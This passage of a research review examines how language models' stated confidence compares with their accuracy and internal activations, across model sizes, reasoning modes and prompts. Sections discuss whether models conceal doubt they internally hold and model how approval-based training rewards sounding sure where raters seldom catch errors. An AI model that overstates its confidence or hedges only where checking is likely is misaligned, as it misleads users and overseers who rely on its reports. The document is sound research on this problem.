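| 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

The AUROC results complicate Shen's conclusion a little. In the smallest Qwen models, stated confidence was useless for ranking answers, but in the largest it was weakly useful, so something besides accuracy did improve. The evidence from the other families is weaker. Llama's AUROC stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 from 1B to 8B. Gemma 3 12B reached 0.64 on TruthfulQA but only 0.51 on the science questions, although it answered 89% of those correctly.

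The advantage of size also depended on the prompt. When Shen reworded the prompt for three of the models on TruthfulQA, all three had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.58, and Qwen2.5 14B's lead over Gemma 3 1B shrank from 0.14 to at most 0.04. Median confidence stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 throughout, while accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%.

The little information in the stated numbers is at the top of the scale. Shen used 200 graded questions to convert Qwen2.5 14B's stated confidence on TruthfulQA into realistic figures. A stated 100% became 94%, and a stated 90% became about 70%. The model gave 90% to a wrong answer about domestic violence law. Few people would read "90% sure" as a warning, but a program with the conversion table could pass that answer to a human.

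Shen looked for confidence thresholds above which a program could accept a model's answers while keeping the error rate among them below 20%, with a statistical guarantee. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a threshold. Two of them were the larger Qwen models on the science questions, where the program could accept nearly everything because the models were already right about 90% of the time. Stated confidence made a real difference only for the 14B model on TruthfulQA, where accepting the most confident 44% of answers lowered the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%.

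Temperature scaling corrected the token probabilities of Kadavath and colleagues' assistant, but it can't correct the worst of these stated confidences because it can move confidence towards 50% but never past it. Qwen2.5 0.5B answered 22.4% of TruthfulQA questions correctly and stated a confidence above 50% almost every time, so no temperature could bring its ECE below about 0.276. Shen reduced it to 0.283 with temperature scaling, and to 0.060 with a correction that can also shift every confidence downwards. The second correction did not affect AUROC.

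*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) also reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 with models of up to 110 billion parameters, as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They found overconfidence at every size, and most of the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy, though in some families stated confidence fell once models passed a certain size. Larger models also made better use of instructions. A prompt that explained what the probability should take into account and gave five examples reduced the larger models' ECE to about 0.07, but it made the stated probabilities of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters less reliable. So a larger model may be able to report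 its confidence better than it does when simply asked how sure it is.

A larger model can be more accurate but just as overconfident, because its confidence can rise along with its accuracy. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images, and measured confidence by agreement among 20 sampled answers instead of asking the models for a number. From the 2B to the 32B version of Qwen3-VL, accuracy rose from 56% to 65% and confidence from 86% to 95%, so the gap was 30 percentage points at both sizes.

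### Where larger models do rank their answers better

The broadest comparison supports a less pessimistic view of scale. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The prompt asked for a short step-by-step analysis, then an answer, then a confidence from 0 to 100. The models included six sizes of Qwen3 that share one design and can each answer either directly or after a long chain of reasoning.

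| Qwen3 | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy with reasoning | ECE with reasoning | AUROC with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.663 | 0.526 | 41.5% | 0.556 | 0.519 |
| 1.7B | 39.9% | 0.499 | 0.584 | 69.5% | 0.249 | 0.686 |
| 4B | 52.9% | 0.370 | 0.691 | 76.6% | 0.165 | 0.783 |
| 8B | 58.7% | 0.320 | 0.712 | 84.0% | 0.073 | 0.764 |
| 14B | 63.2% | 0.266 | 0.704 | 82.9% | 0.096 | 0.750 |
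| 32B | 69.7% | 0.228 | 0.689 | 84.1% | 0.099 | 0.733 |

In the first three columns of figures, accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.90 and 0.93 at every size. As with the chat models on MMLU, that sum is their average confidence if they were overconfident throughout. On that assumption, a model that was right a quarter of the time and one that was right 70% of the time both claimed to be about 90% sure on average. The fall in ECE from 0.663 to 0.228 therefore came almost entirely from accuracy, much as in the constant-confidence example. (The base versions, given the same prompt, stated averages at least as high, with lower AUROC.)

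Unlike the model in that example, the larger Qwen3 models did separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC rose from 0.53 at 0.6B to 0.69 at 4B, then stayed about level. It also rose in other families, from 0.51 to 0.72 between Gemma 3 1B and 27B, and from 0.60 to 0.71 between Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. Llama 3.1 8B did somewhat better here than in Shen's test, possibly because the models analysed the question before they gave a number.

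Discarding responses that couldn't be scored is unlikely to explain the improvement, but the figures for the smallest models still call for some caution. On average, Tao and colleagues discarded 17% of responses because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence. For Qwen3 0.6B, they discarded up to 5,000 of about 12,000 responses.

This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that scale changes nothing, because stated confidence goes from nearly uninformative in very small models to moderately informative in medium-sized ones. It is much weaker evidence that people can see the difference in stated confidence between right and wrong answers, since that difference can be small even with an AUROC of 0.7. Average confidence stays near 90%, which leaves little room for wrong answers to look doubtful. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests how well confidence scores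 hold up when the language varies, also found only a mild improvement with size, and it was inconsistent across models and methods.

### Hard questions and easy ones

The constant-confidence example predicts overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues found both in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models. Across six sets of questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Overconfidence was clear on logic problems from the American law school entrance test, where average accuracy was 59%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for the models, all but Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident.

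The researchers compare this to the hard-easy effect, which psychologists have long observed in people. If confidence is only loosely tied to accuracy, accuracy falls more than confidence on a harder test and rises more on an easier one, even without any special motive or bias. In the extreme case, a model states 90% confidence however hard the test is.

The question format may also have lowered the models' stated confidence. On multiple-choice questions, each model had to give a probability for every option, and the researchers rescaled these to sum to 1. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each option separately, the probabilities added up to far more than 100%. Listing the options together makes it harder to give one of them 95% without taking the others into account. Tian and colleagues found a similar benefit from asking for several guesses.

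Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and guesses their age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the real probability, so the stated probability can be compared with it directly, without marking each guess right or wrong. A guess is very likely to be within 20 years for a man who has reached 80, but very unlikely to be within one year for a young adult.

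The models' stated probabilities rose with the margin, but by less than the real probabilities did. At a margin of one year, the models stated 34% on average when the real probability was about 10%, and at 20 years they stated 81% when it was 92%.

### Reasoning or size

LifeEval also produced the clearest difference between ordinary chat models and reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

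| LifeEval | Average score | Stated confidence | ECE | Correlation of stated and real probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.037 | 0.94 |
| Six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.150 | 0.48 |

Accuracy can't explain the reasoning models' lower ECE here, because they and the chat models scored almost the same, and even the best possible guesses would have averaged only 56.8%. The reasoning models stated lower confidence and adjusted it much more as the task became harder. Claude Haiku 3, the least responsive chat model, stated about 80% on average and barely changed that as the task became harder, so its overconfidence grew almost one for one with difficulty. The chat models also rounded more. Multiples of five made up 91% of their numbers, compared with 61% for the reasoning models.

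Size is a poor explanation for the difference. The only two models in the study that differ mainly in size are Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and the larger one was worse calibrated. The 70B model scored 53.5% with a stated confidence of 72%, and its ECE was 0.185. The 8B model scored 48.4% with a stated confidence of 60%, and its ECE was 0.142. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model, and R1 was trained for reasoning. Their scores were about a point apart, but R1's ECE was 0.031 and V3's was 0.124.

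Qwen3 allows an even closer comparison, because the same model can answer with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, the 4B and 32B models had the same AUROC. Reasoning raised the 4B model's AUROC from 0.691 to 0.783, so it ranked its answers better than the 32B model did without reasoning. Reasoning improved AUROC at every size except 0.6B. ECE fell too, but mostly because reasoning made the models more accurate. With reasoning, accuracy and ECE still add up to 0.91 or more at every size, which suggests that average stated confidence didn't fall and may have risen. Tao and colleagues discarded responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer, which happened mainly with reasoning and probably on hard questions.

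On MMLU-Pro, reasoning improved the ranking of answers by confidence, but overall confidence stayed high. On LifeEval, reasoning also lowered confidence to the right level. The difference may arise because a model can work out LifeEval's mortality probabilities from life tables it may have seen in training. No such table exists for the chance that the model has misremembered a point of law. Good results on LifeEval show that reasoning models can calculate and state a probability, but are weaker evidence that they can tell when their own knowledge is wrong.

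Just telling a model to think step by step doesn't have the same effect. On LifeEval, Michael and colleagues gave that instruction to the chat models too. Tian and colleagues found that it didn't improve stated confidence, and GPT-4 was following it on GSM8K when it gave every answer 100% confidence. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites work by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident, because accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high. Reasoning seems to help when it leads to better answers or exposes a real difficulty, but further reasoning may only add arguments for a wrong answer.

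### Wording without a number

Most people never ask a model for a percentage, so its ordinary wording matters more to them. None of these comparisons of model sizes measures how often models hedge without being asked. Michael and colleagues found 54 replies, among roughly 80,000, in which a model wrote something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". They excluded these replies because they had no rule for scoring them. The prompts required a fixed format with numbers in it, so the count is weak evidence of how often models hedge in normal conversation.

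Tao and colleagues measured hedging in models they had instructed to hedge. Llama 4 Maverick rated how certain each response sounded, with the stated confidence score removed. Averaged over all 80 models, these ratings separated right from wrong answers about 10% better than the stated scores or the token probabilities. Within Qwen3, however, the ratings' AUROC fell with model size, from 0.76 at 0.6B to 0.71 at 32B.

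Small models probably don't hedge better than large ones. Tao and colleagues examined the responses and found that the small models often failed to follow the instructions. The rating model gave these malformed responses low confidence, and many of them were wrong. It may also have detected some errors because it could answer 79% of the same questions. A high AUROC on this measure can therefore come from bad formatting or from the rating model's ability to answer the questions, and neither would appear as doubt to a reader.

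The ratings are weak evidence that larger models sound surer. Accuracy and ECE imply an average rating of at most 0.60 for Qwen3 0.6B and, if the larger model was overconfident throughout, about 0.91 for Qwen3 32B. Some of that increase must come from better formatting, and a fair test would need unprompted answers and human readers.

### Declining to answer

For the strongest models, there is more evidence on how often they decline to answer than on how they word their confidence. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm counts how often it guesses instead of declining. In November 2026, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). In October, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and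 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*).

Differences this large among leading models suggest that how often a model declines to answer depends more on how developers train it than on how capable it is. Suppose two models each fail to answer 40 questions out of 100 correctly. If one answers 59% of those 40 wrongly instead of declining, it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times, while a model with a rate of 4% gives one or two wrong answers and declines the rest.

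The rate doesn't measure stated confidence, because it doesn't record how sure the wrong answers sounded. It also doesn't penalize a model for declining questions it could have answered, so a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The refusal training that Cheang and colleagues tried also led to declining answerable questions. A model with a low rate could thus be good at recognizing which of its answers are wrong, or it could be poor at this but decline unless its confidence is very high. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how often the model would have been right on the questions it declined.

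### The strongest models

Forecasting contests score stated probabilities, and the strongest systems do very well in them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals' team was ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the gap was 20 points.

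This shows that systems built on language models can produce probabilities about as good as an expert's. But a forecasting bot's task is to produce a probability, and its builder can choose the prompt, combine several runs and adjust the number before submitting it. As on LifeEval, the probability describes an event in the world, while "I'm 90% sure" after an ordinary answer describes the answer itself. A model could therefore be excellent at forecasting elections and still be overconfident when it answers questions about dates.

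In a small study, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, the same trivia questions and asked for a confidence with each answer. The results go against the claim of uniform confidence. AUROC was 0.94 for Claude and 0.96 for DeepSeek, far above anything in the earlier studies, and ECE was below 0.05 for both. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among three more samples did (AUROC 0.79 and 0.77), partly because the models repeated some wrong answers in every sample.

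The study used only 99 questions, and Claude got eight of them wrong, so each error accounts for an eighth of its AUROC. Trivia may also produce unusually good results, since a model often either recalls the answer clearly or has only a vague idea. Results were less striking when DeepSeek wrote short biographies and gave its confidence in each claim. Its confidence averaged 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for those that Wikipedia contradicted. A reader would probably take both numbers to mean "fairly sure", though the second is an average of only five claims.

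Meyer and colleagues also checked every answer that the automatic marking had called wrong. Four of DeepSeek's and three of Claude's were right, for example because the model wrote "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell". A right answer marked wrong looks like an overconfident error. As models improve, marking mistakes may make up a larger share of their apparent errors, so tests of strong models could understate how reliable their confidence is unless someone checks the marking.

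Developers could run much larger calibration tests, but they seldom publish any. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3. All the reports covered dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration results. The review isn't exhaustive, and it predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The notable exception is still OpenAI's 2023 calibration plots for GPT-4, which covered token probabilities rather than stated confidence.

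Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that developers report a calibration score beside every benchmark result. This would take little extra work, because the benchmarks already mark each answer right or wrong and the model only has to state its confidence. But ECE alone wouldn't show whether that confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Developers would also need to report AUROC, or the average confidence for right and wrong answers separately.

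## Why stated confidence departs from the internal signal

A model can say it is 90% sure of a wrong answer even when its activations indicate that the answer is doubtful. There are at least three possible explanations.

- *The signal doesn't reach the words.* The activations contain information about whether the answer is right, but the computation that produces the stated confidence makes little use of it.
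- *The model has learned how assistants talk.* When someone asks how sure it is, it gives the kind of number that a confident assistant would give.
- *The model withholds what it knows.* It could report the doubt, but leaves it out.

The first two explanations are compatible, because a learned habit could determine the stated number when the internal signal doesn't, but they lead to different predictions. If the only problem is a missing connection between the signal and the stated number, adding it should improve the numbers without teaching the model any new facts. If habit determines the number, it should change with things unrelated to correctness, such as the format or the character the model is playing.

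A model conceals its doubt only if it meets three conditions. First, its activations indicate that a particular answer is probably wrong. Second, it reports that doubt in some other setting, which shows that it can put the doubt into words. Third, it leaves the doubt out where admitting it would be penalized, such as with a lower rating, so that its statements in the two settings differ mainly on the doubtful answers. Under a looser definition, every overconfident model with a working probe would count as hiding something. A model that writes "90%" everywhere fails the second condition, and one that adds 20 points to every answer in one setting fails the third, because the change isn't concentrated on the doubtful answers.

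### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar make the most direct case that the signal exists but goes unused. They had the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solve problems without any mention of confidence, and fitted a probe to its activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. At layer 21, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy, with accuracy grouped into bins. On new questions, the probe explained at most 55% of the variance.

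They then asked the model to rate its chance of solving each problem, but not to solve it, and fitted a second probe to predict the rating. This probe explained up to 85% of the variance in the ratings.

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity between the accuracy probe and the confidence probe stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle, so these two were about as unrelated as a random pair.

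Comparing single directions can miss a wider overlap, so Miao and Ungar repeated the test with ten directions for each quantity. Removing all ten accuracy directions from the activations left the confidence probe with 96–99% of its explanatory power. The model's rating therefore depends very little on the information that best predicts its accuracy, as the first explanation implies. However, the accuracy signal was weaker in this test. At most layers, the part unique to accuracy explained less than 30% of the variance.

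The relationship also changed with the prompt. For this test, Miao and Ungar computed simpler directions by subtracting the average activations for low stated confidence from those for high, and did the same for accuracy. When the model only rated its chances of solving a problem, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to +0.26. When it had to rate its chances and solve the problem in one response, the directions were opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. Under that prompt, activations associated with higher stated confidence resembled those for problems the model tended to get wrong.

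Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem raises the model's confidence. Their method doesn't support that name very well. The joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had started either. The reversal must come from the request to do both tasks. It may not occur when someone gets an answer first and then asks how sure the model is, which is the usual order in a conversation.

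### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar tested whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes by adding a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers, to the model's activations as it wrote. To build the vector, they gave the model the same question under 11 instructions, ranging from "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities" to no instruction. They then subtracted the average activations behind low ratings from those behind high ratings of the same question, so the question's difficulty cancelled out.

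Adding the vector raised stated confidence, and subtracting the vector lowered it. On mathematics problems, Mistral 7B's average rose from 65% to 99% when the vector was added and fell to 23% when it was subtracted. Vectors from base models also shifted stated confidence in the instruction-tuned versions. Subtracting one lowered the average from 88% to 39% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 88% to 11% in Llama 3.1 8B.

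This transfer shows that post-trained models still have an adjustable level of expressed confidence. Miao and Ungar also take it as a sign that post-training leaves the underlying signal intact and only stops the model from reporting it. But they transferred the vector for stated confidence, not the one for accuracy, so the result leaves open whether post-trained models still contain the accuracy signal. The truth probes on OLMo-3 are better evidence that they do. The instructions used to produce the vector also specified how modest the model should be, so the vector may represent a manner of speaking, which would fit the second explanation at least as well as the first.

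A final experiment connected the two signals by using the accuracy probe to estimate the chance of success on each problem, then choosing the amount of steering that would make the model state that figure. ECE fell from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral, from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. This confirms that the activations contained enough information for much better calibrated confidence. It is weaker evidence about the model's own abilities, because the probe supplies the estimate and the steering only makes the model state it. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

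### When a model forms its confidence

Some information about the answer does affect the stated confidence, at least in a larger model. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the answer it had produced earlier, followed by a line break and a request for its confidence. A language model processes text from left to right, so its computation at the line break cannot depend on the later request. If confidence is already represented there, the model has computed it without the request prompting it.

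Several interventions suggest that the model assesses its answer as soon as the answer ends, stores the result at the line break that follows, and retrieves it when asked for its confidence. Steering the activations at the line break changed the stated confidence, while steering at the next token had no effect. Replacing the activations at the line break with those from a low-confidence answer lowered the confidence stated for a high-confidence answer, although the text stayed the same. Preventing the model from attending to the line break when it stated its confidence changed the number in about 21% of cases. Blocking the question and the answer changed it in about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token.

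The stored result is also more than a copy of the token probabilities. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. But Gemma's stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71) than the average log probability of its answer tokens (0.75). So even in this model, stated confidence leaves out some of the available information about errors.

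Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, found much less evidence that stated confidence depends on the answer. They showed Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B the same question with different answers, up to 30 for each trivia question, and compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible confidence score. For many pairs of answers, the probabilities were almost identical. When they replaced the answer with meaningless padding in another test, on Llama and Mistral 7B, stated confidence remained high. It seems to depend on the question, or on nothing in particular.

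Kumaran and colleagues ran a similar test and got the opposite result. When they replaced the activations of the answer tokens with averages from other questions, Gemma 3 27B's confidence dropped to the lowest category. They used only answers in which the model had been highly confident, and averaged activations may resemble a garbled answer more than padding does. Model size could also matter. Before any extra training, the models in the study by Seo and colleagues had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.56, so their stated confidence contained little information about correctness that changing the answer could disrupt. Nobody has run both tests on the same model.

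Seo and colleagues also trained the models to state different confidence in a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Training on about 1,000 trivia questions raised Gemma's AUROC from 0.53 to 0.77 on trivia and from 0.50 to 0.66 on MMLU, which wasn't part of the training. So few questions can't have taught the model much about MMLU's 57 subjects. It must already have had information that its stated confidence didn't reflect, as we'd expect if the first explanation is right.

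### Components that raise the number

Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that raise stated confidence. They studied two instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, and measured how strongly each favoured high confidence scores (70 to 99) over low ones (0 to 30). They selected questions where the model was confidently wrong and replacing its answer with the correct one sharply lowered its confidence. They then traced which connections in the network accounted for the difference.

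In both models, about 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the preference for high scores. Removing these connections eliminated 74–79% of the preference. The most important components were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across three sets of questions. They overlapped little with the components that retrieve the fact itself. In Qwen, the top ten components for each task had about three in common. The pattern recurred in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

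Overwriting the outputs of the top ten components cut Llama's ECE on one set of factual questions from 0.570 to 0.018, but it doesn't seem to have helped the model identify its wrong answers. Llama probably got only about 20% of the questions right, since temperature scaling, which can't bring confidence below 50%, left an ECE of 0.302. Stating 20% confidence in every answer would give a Brier score of 0.160, and Llama's score after the intervention was 0.161. The components therefore seem to control the general level of stated confidence. Moderate steering did slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.146.

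The second explanation predicts a fixed high level of confidence that doesn't depend on the subject. Zhao and colleagues also argue, based on a substitution test, that these components don't depend on whether an answer is correct. In their example, Qwen says that Henry Feilden was an architect, when he was actually a politician. Replacing "architect" with "politician", "priest" or even "board game" lowered confidence by about the same amount on average. But a perfectly faithful report of internal confidence could behave similarly. If the model considers "architect" the most likely answer, it should be less confident in the alternatives, including the true one. The test shows that stated confidence follows the model's choice rather than the truth, but it doesn't show that stated confidence is unaffected by the model's own doubt.

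A model may also express doubt in words but not in numbers. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on short puzzles about an object in one of three boxes. When the clues left two boxes possible, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of its sentences, when given the option to say "I don't know" it failed to do so in 27% of cases, and when asked for a number it gave the maximum score of 5 in 80% of cases.

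Mazzaccara and colleagues found 20 internal features, recurring patterns of activation, that pushed the model towards words such as "might". Strengthening them corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences and 30 of 82 failures to abstain, but only 1 of 241 overconfident scores. Suppressing them made the model sound certain every time. The researchers conclude that certainty is the model's default and that a small group of features has to override it. These features barely affect the model's numerical score, and concealment doesn't easily explain this, since the model readily writes "might" about the same box. Some of the difference may come from the question, since a model could reasonably answer "5" if it is certain that the clues don't settle the matter.

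### Whose answer it is and who is speaking

The clearest evidence that stated confidence depends on conversational role comes from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. They showed each model a question with one of its four options as the answer, either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

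| Model | P(True) | Stated percentage | Chosen phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average of the six | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The effect on P(True) was smaller in the larger model of every family. The effect on stated percentages was smaller in the larger Llama model but much bigger in the larger Qwen and Gemma models, so increasing model size doesn't reliably remove it.

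Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model is more confident in its own answers because it treats having produced an answer as evidence for it. But they placed all four options in the assistant's turn, including ones the model would never have chosen. The model therefore gave higher confidence to answers that only appeared to be its own, which fits a learned habit of expressing confidence in whatever the assistant has said. The effect is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which would raise confidence in the user's answers. The percentage prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" and "the answer"), which may account for a little of the difference.

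This is the closest any of these experiments comes to concealment. The models gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when a user appeared to offer them, but up to 60% when the answers appeared to be their own. So the models could express doubt about these answers, but didn't in the second setting. The third condition remains unmet. Confidence generally rose for right and wrong answers alike, though it had less room to rise for right answers that already had high confidence. Neither prompt gave the models anything to lose by expressing doubt. A better test would use a probe to find answers the model internally doubts, and check whether confidence rises more for those answers when the model has something to lose by admitting doubt.

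Stated confidence also changes with the character a model has learned to play. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes training copies of the same models on first-person reactions that imply either low or high self-worth. On a scale from 1 to 9, the copies trained on low self-worth stated confidence about 1.4 to 2.5 points lower. Self-worth contains no information about whether an answer is right, so this result strongly favours the second explanation.

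An attempt to trace the habit to particular training texts is less convincing. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, used models with public training data, mainly from the OLMo family. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts about its subject and ten that only talked about confidence, and estimated which had more influence on the number the model stated. Texts about the subject had more influence in 44% of the comparisons for OLMo 2 13B and 59% for the 7B version. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may be imitating expressions of certainty. However, the results hardly changed when they left the stated number out of the calculation. They treat this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that the method doesn't measure why the model stated that number.

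The experiments favour a combination of the first two explanations. Small models contain information about their errors that is mostly not reflected in their stated confidence, which is partly determined by role, format and character. How models come to state confidence this way, and whether rewards for approval strengthen the tendency, are separate questions.

### Measurements that are still missing

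None of these studies measures how the connection between the internal accuracy signal and the stated number changes with size within one model family. Miao and Ungar say their result might not hold in larger models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest substitute. It compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 models and found an average correlation of only 0.135 across individual answers. The correlation tended to rise with size in base models, but stayed flat or fell in instruction-tuned ones.

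The trend in base models suggests that larger ones report their internal confidence somewhat better. Zhang and colleagues found that small base models mostly rated their confidence 8 or 10 out of 10, while larger ones used more of the scale. The flat trend after instruction tuning is harder to interpret. Large instruction-tuned models often give their chosen answer a token probability close to 1, which leaves too little variation for a strong correlation with stated confidence. A probe would be a better measure of internal confidence in these models.

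Comparing checkpoints from successive stages of post-training would show when the pattern appears. Xia and colleagues compared some, but post-training moved their measure in opposite directions in different models. Zhao and colleagues identify this comparison as the next step for their method. Researchers could train an accuracy probe and a confidence probe on the base model, then apply both after instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. If the accuracy probe kept working but stated confidence stopped tracking it, post-training would have broken the link between them. If the two were already unrelated in the base model, as in Qwen2.5-7B, post-training would mainly have raised the level of stated confidence.

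Outside researchers can study only the behaviour of the leading closed models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that current leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on a measure of how closely their wording follows the agreement among their repeated answers, where 1 is a perfect match. The measure weights every level of internal confidence equally, so a model that always sounded completely certain would score about 0.5. The leading models typically do modestly better than that at best. The score can't show whether the internal signal fails to reach the wording, habitual phrasing replaces it, or the model withholds it.

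## Why training on approval rewards sounding sure

If stating high confidence is partly a learned habit, approval-based training is an obvious possible source. A rater who can't check an answer has to judge it partly by how it reads, and a firm answer may read better than a hesitant one. Simple algebra shows when that preference would reward a model for sounding surer than it should.

### A small model of the incentive

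The numbers in this model are illustrative, not measured. An assistant gives an answer that is right with probability $p$, and words it either confidently or with a hedge. If the answer is wrong, the rater catches the error with probability $d$. A confident answer earns $-k$ points if the rater catches an error and 1 point otherwise. A hedged answer earns $h$ points, which is less than 1 because the rater finds it less useful.

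The rater catches a confident answer out with probability $(1-p)d$, which costs the assistant $1+k$ points. Its expected reward is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)\,d\,(1+k),$$

and sounding confident pays when this is more than $h$, or

$$1-p < \frac{1-h}{d(1+k)}.$$

With $h = 0.7$ and $k = 1$, the result depends heavily on how often the rater catches errors.

| Chance of catching an error ($d$) | Confidence pays when $p$ is above |
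|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0 (it always pays) |

When the rater catches only a fifth of errors, the assistant scores highest by sounding sure even of an answer that is 70% likely to be wrong, and when the rater catches fewer than 15%, even of one that is certainly wrong. The assistant can learn to do this without thinking about raters, because reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring wording more likely.

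The model's assumptions favor hedging, since a hedged answer earns 0.7 even if the rater finds a mistake in it. If it earned nothing when the rater found a mistake, a confident answer would earn more on average above $p = 0.71$ at $d = 0.8$, and at every $p$ at $d = 0.2$.

Better self-knowledge doesn't change these rewards. Suppose half of the assistant's answers are 95% likely to be right and the other half 40%. If it can't tell them apart, each answer is 67.5% likely to be right, and at $d = 0.2$ a confident answer earns 0.87 on average. If it can, a confident answer earns 0.98 in the good half and 0.76 in the doubtful half. Both are more than 0.7, so the assistant should still sound sure of everything, and its average reward is still 0.87.

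At $d = 0.8$, the assistant does get more reward if it can tell which half of its answers are doubtful. A confident answer in that half would receive only 0.04, so the assistant should hedge there and stay confident elsewhere, for an average reward of 0.81. If it couldn't tell which answers were doubtful, the best it could do would be to hedge on all of them, for an average of 0.70.

The reward depends on $(1-p)d$, the chance that the answer is wrong and the rater notices. With the same $h$ and $k$, sounding sure gets more reward on average than hedging whenever this product is below 0.15. An answer on an obscure subject might be 60% likely to be wrong, but if raters catch only a tenth of such errors, the product is 0.06 and sounding sure gets more reward. An answer on a familiar subject might be only 20% likely to be wrong, but if raters catch nine errors in ten, the product is 0.18 and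 hedging gets more. An assistant that learned this perfectly would hedge where its answers are easy to check, which isn't always where they are likely to be wrong. Greater capability could make this worse if the remaining errors are harder to notice.

### What reward models prefer

In practice, a reward model stands in for the rater. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, one preferred ($y_c$) and one rejected ($y_r$), by minimising

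$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr),$$

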